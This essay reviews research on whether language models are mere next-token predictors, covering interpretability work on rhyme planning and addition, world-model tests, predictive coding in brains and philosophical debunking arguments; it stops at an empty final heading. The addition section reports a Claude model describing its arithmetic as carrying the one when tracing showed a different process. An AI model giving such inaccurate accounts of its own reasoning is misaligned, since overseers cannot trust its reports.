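When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

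When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also insert a word they chose, such as "green", and make the model write towards it. In a sample of 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break. The features for the planned word "rabbit" also affected the middle of the line, where they helped to produce the word "like".

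This is consistent with training on next-token prediction. In a rhyming poem, the words in the middle of a line depend partly on the word that will end it, so a network that already has a candidate for the ending can predict the middle better.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. At the end of the first line, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme in all three families, especially in larger models. But when they altered that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it.

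*What's the Plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by adding a suitable pattern. This can be consistent with Ma and Rui's result, because a model can respond to an inserted plan even if it doesn't normally make one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore uses a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal pattern must affect both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models plan in this sense in simple cases, such as choosing "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" is coming, but even large models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

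### Adding 36 and 59

Astral Codex Ten argues that people and language models, whatever objective shaped them, both do arithmetic by "good, normal" steps, such as following the order of operations and carrying the one. We can check the claim about carrying against Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give the correct answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

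The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe what the network did. The researchers traced the calculation for this version of the question too and found the same two routes as before. They suggest the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

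This is still arithmetic, although it differs from the method children learn at school. People also memorise sums of single digits and estimate totals. The same features operate in texts that contain no written sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The right answer, 1995, is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. If the model had only memorised the reference, there would be no reason for this replacement to change the last digit to 8.

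The description is more accurate for the order of operations than for carrying. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers, the order in which a person would calculate them, although the model didn't write down 21 or 42. The researchers changed the model's internal numbers at different depths and confirmed that each step mattered where its pattern appeared. The model therefore followed the normal sequence of steps, but we can't tell from this whether it did each step in a normal way.

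A model can also write out its steps. If it writes "carry the 1" and then uses that 1 to add the tens, carrying is part of how it reaches the answer, even if the network adds the single digits in an unfamiliar way.

### Concepts that never appear in the output

The same 2026 study looked for such unwritten steps more generally. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change to the internal numbers would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. This gave them a pattern for each word, which they could look for at each layer.

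One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that also depended on an unstated fact, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

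The "spider" pattern might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate fact with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model seems to use that fact before it has worked out the answer.

The method also gave more evidence of planning in verse. After "The soldier marched into the night", the pattern for "fight" appeared at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing that pattern with the one for "light" at every token changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so this example meets the stricter definition of planning.

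Line breaks were different. When the model had to state how many characters were in a line, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. But the same replacement didn't affect where it ended a line when it was continuing the text. The model therefore uses a count it can put into words to state the length of a line, and a separate representation of the same information to decide where to end one.

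In the last few layers, the patterns for unstated concepts give way to those for the next token. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was prominent in the middle layers, but the last layers contained the next piece of the sentence. "It is predicting the next token" describes the last layers fairly well, but it is much less informative about the middle layers, where the model was representing a fruit unrelated to the next token.

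### A board game and a law of gravity

Researchers also disagree about whether predicting sequences leads a network to learn a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces the sequence. In an influential early test, reported in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still use probes to identify which squares were occupied, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that probes worked better when they classified each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

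Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such a network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small number of examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relied on the position should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. Four other types of network improved after learning the game, but none scored above 0.69.

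The researchers also trained networks to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to represent enough of the board to predict the next move and to leave out the rest.

Two positions with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later. A transformer may be able to handle this without keeping a full board, because it can go back to the complete list of moves at every turn and work out what it needs. This would reconcile the two sets of results. Othello-GPT can use information about the squares to choose legal moves, as Li's interventions showed, without relying on the full board when it learns an unrelated task.

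Vafa and colleagues' other main experiment was about planets. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from their shapes, and Newton later explained those orbits by a law of gravity that also applied to much else. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

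m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all.

The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits extremely well without learning anything that helps it recover the law behind them. But we shouldn't take the odd formulas as laws that the network follows, since a program that searches for a formula will return one even when the predictions it is given are muddled. The force may also have been unusually hard to learn. It depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the planet's positions because a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. This can't explain the whole failure, because the network could still have learned that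 the force on a given planet falls with the square of the distance.

In a 2023 study by Lemos and others, which Vafa and colleagues cite, a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. The transformer's failure therefore doesn't show that gravity can't be learned from orbits, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear. The planetary transformer was also small and trained only on positions, while a general language model is trained on text that includes physics textbooks, so we can't infer from one what the other represents.

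### How much these studies cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. The rhyme and addition studies therefore don't show that most of a model's answers come from mechanisms this orderly. Some of the unexplained answers might depend on little more than familiar sequences of words.

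The tools are also approximate. The second network that supplies the features doesn't perfectly imitate the original, and the tracing method leaves out how the model determines which earlier tokens to draw on. Interventions on the original model help correct for this, but researchers sometimes have to make them unnaturally strong. Lindsey and colleagues had to increase the "synonym" pattern to six times its usual strength to turn requests for an opposite into requests for a synonym. The 2026 method finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. In one set of tests, replacing a concept such as France with another such as China gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

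Anthropic ran the studies of line breaks, rhyme, addition and unstated concepts on its own models. It has a commercial interest in how people see those models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public. Anthropic invited outside commentary on the 2026 study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the study was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with one of its researchers. Their scrutiny is useful, but they didn't independently repeat the experiments.

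Several groups have tried the methods on open models. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the tracing work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes features in open models that respond to particular positions in a line, much like those in Claude. The group also found that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss what they do in counting. Results for rhyme have been more mixed, as most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested didn't depend on the information their probe had found.

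### What the objective determines

We can work out from the training objective which distinctions a successful model has to make. Suppose two texts are equally common, and a line break should always follow one and never the other. A network that can't tell them apart does best by giving a line break a probability of 0.5 after both, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. Distinguishing them can reduce this loss to nearly zero. So if a model predicts line breaks accurately in unfamiliar texts, something in it must keep track of how much room is left on the line.

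But the objective doesn't determine how the model does this. It could count with a single quantity, a curve in six dimensions or a method nobody has thought of, as long as the predictions are equally good. The objective also does little to make a model represent facts that don't improve its predictions, such as the mass of a light planet or the parts of an Othello board that don't affect the coming moves. The model may still represent such facts if they happen to come with others that do help.

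Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network with the same objective and the same data. Each learned to predict the next move of a simulated walker that moved left, moved right or stayed still on a line of five positions. After training, the move each network rated most likely was always legal. The researchers then measured, as they had with Othello, whether each network treated different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same position. The scores ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an LSTM, an older type of network. Someone who knew only the training objective and the record of legal moves could not have told these networks apart.

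## Checking whether the human brain is a predictor in the same sense

Some people who dislike the label "next-token predictor" accept that it fits language models but reply that humans are predictors too. They may mean that brains learn by predicting what the senses will report, that listeners guess the next word of a sentence, or just that each brain state leads to another. The last claim is trivially true, but the other two need evidence.

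### Matching people and models level by level

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, set out a detailed version of the reply in February 2026. He describes people and language models on four levels.

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The process that designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | AI companies, which want profit |
| The main way of learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
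| What the learning produces | A model of the world and ordinary thoughts, such as the steps of a sum | Probably a model of the world and similar steps |
| The circuits underneath | Cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Character counts on a twisting curve |

Alexander argues that the human genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know. Its roughly 3 billion chemical letters, of four kinds, hold about 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The genome also couldn't contain a child's native language or her mother's face. Evolution instead gave us ways to learn from experience. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the errors.

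Learning to predict sensations can teach someone about the world. A person who meets a tiger will be much better at predicting what she is about to see, hear and feel if she knows that tigers pounce and bite. When a teacher says "three plus three is", a child who can add will predict the next word. Alexander admits this example is oversimplified. A child could memorise that sum, but she couldn't memorise every sum she might hear.

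Alexander argues that people are predictors on the same level as language models. Both learn by prediction, though he calls the resemblance very close rather than exact. He says a model is also not a predictor on the levels where a person isn't one. Someone doing a sum thinks about the sum, not about her next sensation, and Alexander expects what happens inside a model to be similar.

He concedes that his simpler comparison, between next-token prediction and selection for reproduction, is slightly inaccurate. It pairs the outer process that shaped people with the method by which models learn, when reproduction should be paired with a company's profit. He keeps the comparison as a teaching aid because many of the people he is arguing with haven't heard that brains may learn by predicting.

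The mismatch matters more than he suggests. Selection affects a person's neural connections only through her genes, which influence how her brain grows and learns. Pretraining adjusts every weight in a model according to how the change would affect the prediction of the next token. We should therefore expect next-token prediction to constrain a model's weights more tightly than reproduction constrains a person's thoughts. It would be fairer to compare the model with another system that learned by prediction, so it matters whether the brain is one.

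### Predicting an input and producing a state

The position and speed of a pendulum now, together with any push it receives, determine its position and speed a moment later:

next state = f(current state, outside influences)

A kettle, a brain and a computer running a language model all produce their own next states, apart from any element of chance. If "the brain is a next-state predictor" means only that brains do this, the description fits every physical system and we learn nothing about brains from it.

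A predictor in the useful sense forms an expectation about an input before it arrives. If the input differs from the expectation, the system changes itself so that similar errors become smaller. A pendulum doesn't qualify because it forms no expectations. A printed tide table contains predictions, but it doesn't qualify either because it doesn't change when they are wrong.

A language model meets this definition during pretraining. When it later answers a question, it produces text, and there is no correct next token to check its output against. People also do both. A listener may predict her friend's next word, then choose her own words when she replies.

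In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that people also generate words and evaluate them before they speak. That doesn't distinguish people from all language models, since a model that writes out its reasoning can reject a draft before it answers. Another reader wrote "Look on my works, ye mighty, and..." and asked whether he had caught the others predicting the next token. Readers who know Shelley's poem will have supplied "despair", which shows that people can predict words, but not that they learned language by predicting them.

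### How predictive coding works

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built an influential computer model of predictive coding in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first analyses what we see. In their model, higher areas send predictions to lower areas, and lower areas send back the part of the input that the predictions missed. In its simplest form,

error = I − Ur

where I is a list of the brightnesses in a small patch of an image, r is a list of how active the model's neurons are, and U contains the strengths of their connections. Ur is the prediction.

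The error has two effects. While the model is looking at one image, the error changes the neurons' activity until the prediction fits the image as well as it can. Over many images, it also slowly changes the connections:

change in U = learning rate × error × r

Suppose one neuron is connected to two pixels, and each connection has a strength of 1. The pixels have brightnesses of 4 and 2. The neuron's best activity is 3, so it predicts 3 and 3, and the errors are 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connections change by 0.3 and −0.3, to 1.3 and 0.7. The next time the image appears, the neuron can predict about 3.94 and 2.12, which is nearly right.

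Rao and Ballard trained a larger network on patches from five photographs of natural scenes. After several thousand patches, its lower-level neurons responded to edges and bars, as many neurons in the visual cortex do. The network may also explain why some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but much less to one that extends beyond the area they cover. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher level of the network could predict the middle of a long line from its surroundings, which left little error. An isolated short line was harder to predict. Of the 32 neurons that signalled errors, 28 showed this effect, but only 5 still did after Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from the higher level.

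However, the photographs were still images, so the network predicted each patch from its own higher-level summary of the current input and didn't predict the next input. Rao and Ballard described how to add predictions over time, but they didn't need them for these results. Evidence for their model therefore supports the idea that the brain compares its input with an internal prediction, but it doesn't show that the brain learns by predicting the next sensation.

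### Comparing the two learning signals

A language model learns from a similar difference. Its last layer gives each token a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. If z is a token's score, its probability is

p = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

To see how each score should change, we take the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that score, which works out as

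slope = p − y

where y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. In other words, the slope is the predicted probability minus the actual one.

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.04, and the text continues with "Paris", the slopes are −0.1 and 0.04. Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score for "Paris" slightly and lowers the one for "Lyon". If the text had continued with "Lyon", the slopes would have been 0.9 and −0.96, and the correction much larger.

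Both systems therefore learn from the gap between their predictions and the actual input, and neither needs labelled data. Their formulas can fairly be called "very close", but the systems use the gap differently. A language model's training program works backwards from the last layer to calculate how every weight contributed to the loss. In Rao and Ballard's network, each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends, which a real connection between neurons could plausibly do. The network also uses the error to interpret the image it is given, whereas a language model has no error signal when it answers a question.

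### Do listeners predict the next word?

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for next-word prediction in people listening to a story. They first measured how well people predict when asked to. Volunteers read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed each word before seeing it, with 50 people guessing each of about 5,000 words. On average, 28 per cent guessed correctly, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time. People and GPT-2 tended to predict the same words well (a correlation of 0.79), and the most popular human guess matched GPT-2's for 49 per cent of the words.

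Nine patients with epilepsy then listened to the podcast without any instruction to predict. Doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains to prepare for treatment. The researchers represented each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and used these numbers to estimate the activity at each electrode before and after the patient heard the word. The estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the activity before the word fitted the predicted word better than the word the patient heard, and the activity afterwards fitted the word the patient heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability.

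Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word. They didn't claim that the two use the same mechanism, and they left it to later studies to determine whether the brain uses such predictions to learn language. Alexander's argument requires that it does. An adult who learned a language without relying on prediction might still use what she knows to predict the next word.

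*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three existing sets of brain recordings. People had read short passages or listened to stories in a scanner, or read sentences while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers gave each model the same text, used its internal numbers to estimate the brain's responses, and tested the estimates on text they had held back. They scored each model against a ceiling, the best result they could expect from such noisy recordings.

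GPT2-xl, a larger version of GPT-2, came close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on two of the data sets and reached 32 per cent on the one with spoken stories. But the ceilings were low. For the first two data sets, they were correlations of 0.32 and 0.17, so a perfect score meant accounting for about 10 per cent or 3 per cent of the variation in the recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with how well a model matched the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing".

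Their tests of untrained models make this harder to accept. With random weights, GPT2-xl averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling, only about 20 per cent lower than after training. A random network has not learned to predict anything, so much of its resemblance to the brain must come from something else, such as the way it combines information from nearby words.

### Why a good match doesn't show that brains predict

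A model that learned by predicting words might match the brain because the brain also learns that way. It might also match because predicting words requires it to represent grammar and meaning, which the brain represents for other reasons. Antonello and Huth (2024) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*.

The researchers scanned five people while each listened to about five hours of stories, and took 97 sets of internal numbers from various language programs. Some programs predicted words, while others translated text or labelled parts of speech. For each set, the researchers measured how well it matched the brain scans and how useful it was for several other purposes.

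| What the internal numbers were good for | Correlation with how well they matched the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Reproducing the internal numbers of other language programs in general | 0.86 |
| Reproducing those of an English-to-German translator | 0.78 |

If the top row implied that the brain is a predictor, the bottom row would imply that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, but none of the five people spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think it more likely that numbers that capture a lot about language are useful for all of these purposes.

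They also compared the layers of GPT-2. The last layer of the smallest version is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth of its twelve layers matched the brain best. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not improve the match anywhere in the cortex. If some part of the brain held predictions of the next word in the same form as GPT-2, adding the last layer should have improved the match there.

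This second argument counts against the idea that the brain represents an exact next word, but the brain could still have learned by prediction. Next-token training also shaped GPT-2's middle layers, and work on other models suggests that middle layers can represent concepts that never become the next token. A brain that had learned by prediction could resemble those layers. Antonello and Huth argue only that the brain comparisons are not evidence for predictive coding, and accept that their results are not evidence against it. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* matches the order of a model's layers to the timing of brain responses. This leaves the same question open, since any system that builds up meaning in stages might show a similar order.

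Goldstein's recordings contained signs of a word before the patient had heard it, which seemed to avoid this problem. However, those signs could appear even if the patient predicted nothing, because neighbouring words are related. Someone who knows that the current word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous one was "Sherlock". A statistical program given "Holmes" can therefore partly estimate how the brain responded to "Sherlock" a moment earlier, which would look as if the patient had predicted "Holmes".

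Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by running the same analysis on brain recordings and on the audiobook the listeners had heard. The magnetic brain recordings, from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, showed the same signs of prediction. In the audiobook, the analysis could also estimate the sound before each word from the word itself, and it did better when the word was predictable. An audio recording can't predict anything, so both audio results must have come from patterns in the language.

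The researchers tried to remove these patterns, for example by leaving out pairs of words that occurred more than once, but the effects remained in the sound. They got the same results with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used. In another data set, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. Predictable words had no clear advantage in their brain recordings or in the sound.

The objection also applies to Goldstein's finding about wrong guesses. Although the guessed word was never in the recording, GPT-2 computed its guess from the preceding words, so brain activity that was only a response to those words could still fit the guess.

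Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict words. Many studies have found that people read unexpected words more slowly, and the review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that how surprising a word is predicts the size of the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after the word begins. But both effects come after the word, and some researchers think they reflect the effort of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence. It is very likely that listeners often anticipate what is coming, but brain recordings have not yet shown that they do so for every word, or that they learned their language by prediction.

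### What else shapes a brain

Prediction alone would not be enough for an animal to decide what to do. Alexander's example includes the burst of pain as the tiger's jaws close on someone's arm. A person could stand still and predict that pain without error. She runs because the pain would matter to her even if she expected it.

Brains learn about rewards partly through prediction errors. Some neurons that release dopamine become more active when a reward is larger than expected and less active when it is smaller. The error concerns how good an outcome was, and it makes the animal more or less likely to repeat what it did. The closest equivalent in a language model is reinforcement learning in post-training, which also makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers choose the model's reward, whereas an animal's rewards depend largely on what its body needs.

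A baby can also change what she is about to sense. If she wants to know whether a cup will fall, she can push it off the table and learn what the push causes, rather than only what usually happens next. In pretraining, the next token is already in the text, and the model can't change it. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference too, because the model learns from text it has written, and some models also learn from the results of programs they run.

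People keep learning throughout their lives. Someone who learns a new colleague's name on Monday can still know it on Friday because her brain has changed. A language model's weights, however, stay fixed during a conversation. The model can use anything in the text it is given, and some products save notes for later, but the weights change only when its developers train it again.

Brains also start with more structure than the argument from the genome's size suggests. A foal can usually walk within a few hours of birth, though Alexander mentions walking as something evolution left for us to learn. The genome can provide this ability without listing every connection, just as a short set of instructions can produce a large wall.

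Researchers disagree about how much of language is inborn. *Brain-AI convergence* contrasts the older theory that the core of language is innate with computational work showing that networks can learn abilities once thought unlearnable. But networks learn from far more words than children do. Goldstein and colleagues cite estimates that children hear tens of thousands of words a day. At 30,000 a day, a child would hear about 110 million words by age ten. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is nearly 100,000 times as large. Children may need less because they start with useful structure, or because they can see what people are talking about and ask questions. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that their untrained networks may resemble a brain whose inborn structure lets it learn language quickly, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

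### Can a broad prediction theory be wrong?

Some theorists try to explain these differences as prediction too, by treating needs as expectations and actions as ways of making expectations come true. Critics reply that an animal that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen. Defenders answer that animals have evolved to expect to be fed and warm, so a hungry animal in a dark room has a growing prediction error and will leave.

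This answer works only if we call hunger an expectation. We could then say that an animal eats because it expects to be fed, and that a male emperor penguin fasts for weeks because it expects to guard its egg. If we choose the expectation after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour could count against the theory.

Antonello and Huth make a similar complaint about language. Supporters of predictive coding could dismiss the comparison of GPT-2's layers by saying that the brain predicts ideas rather than words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but they ask what result would then show the theory is false.

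The best reply is to propose specific models that could fail. If feedback from a higher visual area suppresses a neuron's response to long lines, as in Rao and Ballard's network, switching off that area should weaken the suppression. Experiments on anaesthetised monkeys had found such an effect. This evidence isn't decisive because, as Rao and Ballard pointed out, neurons within one area can also inhibit each other. But the opposite result would have been a serious problem for their model.

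Researchers can also make the idea that the brain predicts more than the next word precise enough to test. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, trained networks to predict the words of a story using context from five time scales. In brain scans of listeners, they found that surprise at these scales corresponded to activity along a pathway from the temporal to the parietal lobe, an order they might not have found. Such results support the particular models tested, but they aren't evidence that everything else the brain does is also prediction.

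### How far the comparison holds

At the outer level, the comparison between evolution and AI companies is loose. Companies can foresee some results of their choices, while evolution has no foresight. Companies can also start a new model from the weights of an old one, but a child inherits none of the vocabulary her parents learned. Alexander uses the similarity that both processes produce a learner without specifying most of what it will know.

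Alexander's thesis depends most on the level of learning, where the evidence is uneven. We know that pretraining works by predicting the next token because engineers wrote the program that does it, but the idea that brains learn mainly by predicting their next sensation is a hypothesis. It has some support in vision and much less direct support in language, where most studies are of adults who already know the language. A safer claim is that people probably learn partly by prediction, along with reward, experiment and whatever they are born with. Alexander allows that people and models may differ in important ways, but he traces the differences to their histories and the prediction tasks each was trained on, although hunger and pain don't come from a prediction task.

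Comparing the brain with a language model at the level of thoughts requires evidence about each task, because one Claude model followed the usual order of operations but another added two numbers by a method no school teaches. We could not have inferred either fact from proof that brains learn by prediction.

Alexander compares Claude's curve for counting characters with a group of cells near the hippocampus that help to track location. Each cell fires at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, so the pattern repeats in two directions, and its possible states form a surface like that of a ring doughnut. Both circuits represent a simple quantity in a surprising geometrical form. Alexander attributes this to a shared process of learning by prediction, but the shapes alone can't show that, because they might also be useful to a system that acquired its circuits in another way.

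If researchers discovered that children learn to speak mainly through imitation and reward, Alexander would be wrong that people are predictors on the same level as language models. He could still be right that we can't infer a system's thoughts from the objective it was trained on, because that claim doesn't depend on how children learn.

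## Judging the step from "just a predictor" to "cannot think"

People who call a language model "just a predictor" often conclude that it cannot think. Written out in full, their argument includes a premise that they rarely state:

1. We can truly call a language model a predictor.
2. If we can truly call a system a predictor, it has no thought or understanding.
3. So a language model has no thought or understanding.

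The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "predictor" means the same thing in each. If a predictor is anything that produces each word with some probability given the words before it, then a language model is a predictor, but so is every human speaker, and people think. If a predictor is a system that looks up which word usually follows the last few, such a system more plausibly has no thoughts, but the studies of line breaks, rhyme and addition suggest that some models don't work this way.

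"Predictor" can also refer to how a model learned. But *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the training method doesn't settle which abilities a model can develop. Anyone who rules out thought because of the training has to explain why no system trained that way could think.

### The redescription fallacy

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls a common version of this mistake the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some mental ability because we can describe its workings in humbler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

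A reductive description can sometimes rule out an ability, but the critic has to show that nothing fitting the description could have that ability. A music box plays its tune with pins on a turning cylinder. If someone claims that it can play whatever tune is requested, "it's just a cylinder with fixed pins" is a good reply, because fixed pins can only pluck the same notes in the same order. "It's just hammers and strings" is a bad reply to the claim that a piano can play a chord, because hammers and strings can produce one.

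In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies, after a large team has written a sensible one in advance for everything a judge might ask. The machine would talk just like a person, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. "It just looks up stored answers" would therefore be a serious objection to a language model if it were true.

The conclusion that a language model cannot think is sometimes partly true. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks can memorise millions of examples, even with random labels, and that language models have reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word. They suggest starting from the assumption that a model is only retrieving what it has memorised, then seeing whether the evidence refutes it. "It just predicts the next token" can't serve as this starting assumption, because it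 is equally true of a model that retrieves an answer and a model that works it out.

### The same standard for people

Aaronson calls this style of dismissal "Justaism" in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he posted in February 2024 while working part-time for OpenAI. The argument is that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, so AI could never take over from humanity. He objects that what AI will be able to do and whether it truly thinks are separate questions. Someone could consistently answer yes to either one and no to the other.

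A reader of Aaronson's blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and to learn. Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. That is a fair answer to someone who expects a machine without thoughts to have little effect on the world, but it doesn't show that GPT interprets anything.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrow Aaronson's term and reply that humans are "just next-child producers". They use the joke to argue that anyone who reduces a language model to its training objective should explain why we shouldn't reduce people in the same way. The comparison with neurons makes the point more directly, because "neurons firing" describes what happens in someone's brain as she thinks, while the joke about children describes how her species evolved.

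The parity argument is that if a true description in non-mental terms ruled out thought in a model, an equally true one would rule it out in us. The argument requires only one true description of people that leaves out their thoughts, and we have several. It doesn't depend on whether brains also learn by predicting, though Astral Codex Ten argues that they do.

A critic can accept the result for people too. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued that beliefs and desires, as we ordinarily conceive of them, may not exist, and that neuroscience may replace our talk of them. Few people who dismiss chatbots want to go that far. More often, they say that people have something models lack, such as a body, contact with the world or intentions. That may well be right, but it is a different argument, because it rests on what models lack rather than on the fact that they are predictors.

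Hussain and colleagues discuss the claim that a model can't think because it is "just a machine". The claim is true but uninteresting if we define thinking as something only humans do, since that definition would also rule out thought in chimpanzees.

### Four debunking arguments

When someone tells a joke or solves a puzzle, we normally take it as evidence of a mind. A debunking argument tries to show that the same behaviour is not evidence of a mind in a language model, because of how the model learned or how it works. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, divide these arguments into four kinds. (Two of the four philosophers work at Google, which makes language models.)

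A superfluity argument claims that something else fully explains a system's behaviour, so we don't need to suppose it has a mind. An exclusion argument claims that the system lacks something a mind requires, so a mind couldn't be the explanation. Either argument can be based on how the system was trained or on how it works.

| Based on | Superfluity: we needn't suppose a mind | Exclusion: a mind isn't possible here |
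|---|---|---|
| Training | The model says that it has experiences because it learned from text in which people describe theirs | Only a history of real communication produces understanding, and the model learned by predicting words |
| Mechanism | The model seems to assert things, but this is only next-token prediction, so it needs no beliefs | The model avoids "pain" in a game, but it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body |

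Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument to succeed. The debunking explanation must be better than the mental one, and the two must compete, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second.

Suppose you hear a creak upstairs at night and fear a burglar. Wood contracting in the cold could explain the creak instead. A floorboard certainly vibrated, but that is no reason to doubt there is a burglar, because a burglar would also make it vibrate.

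### A logic problem

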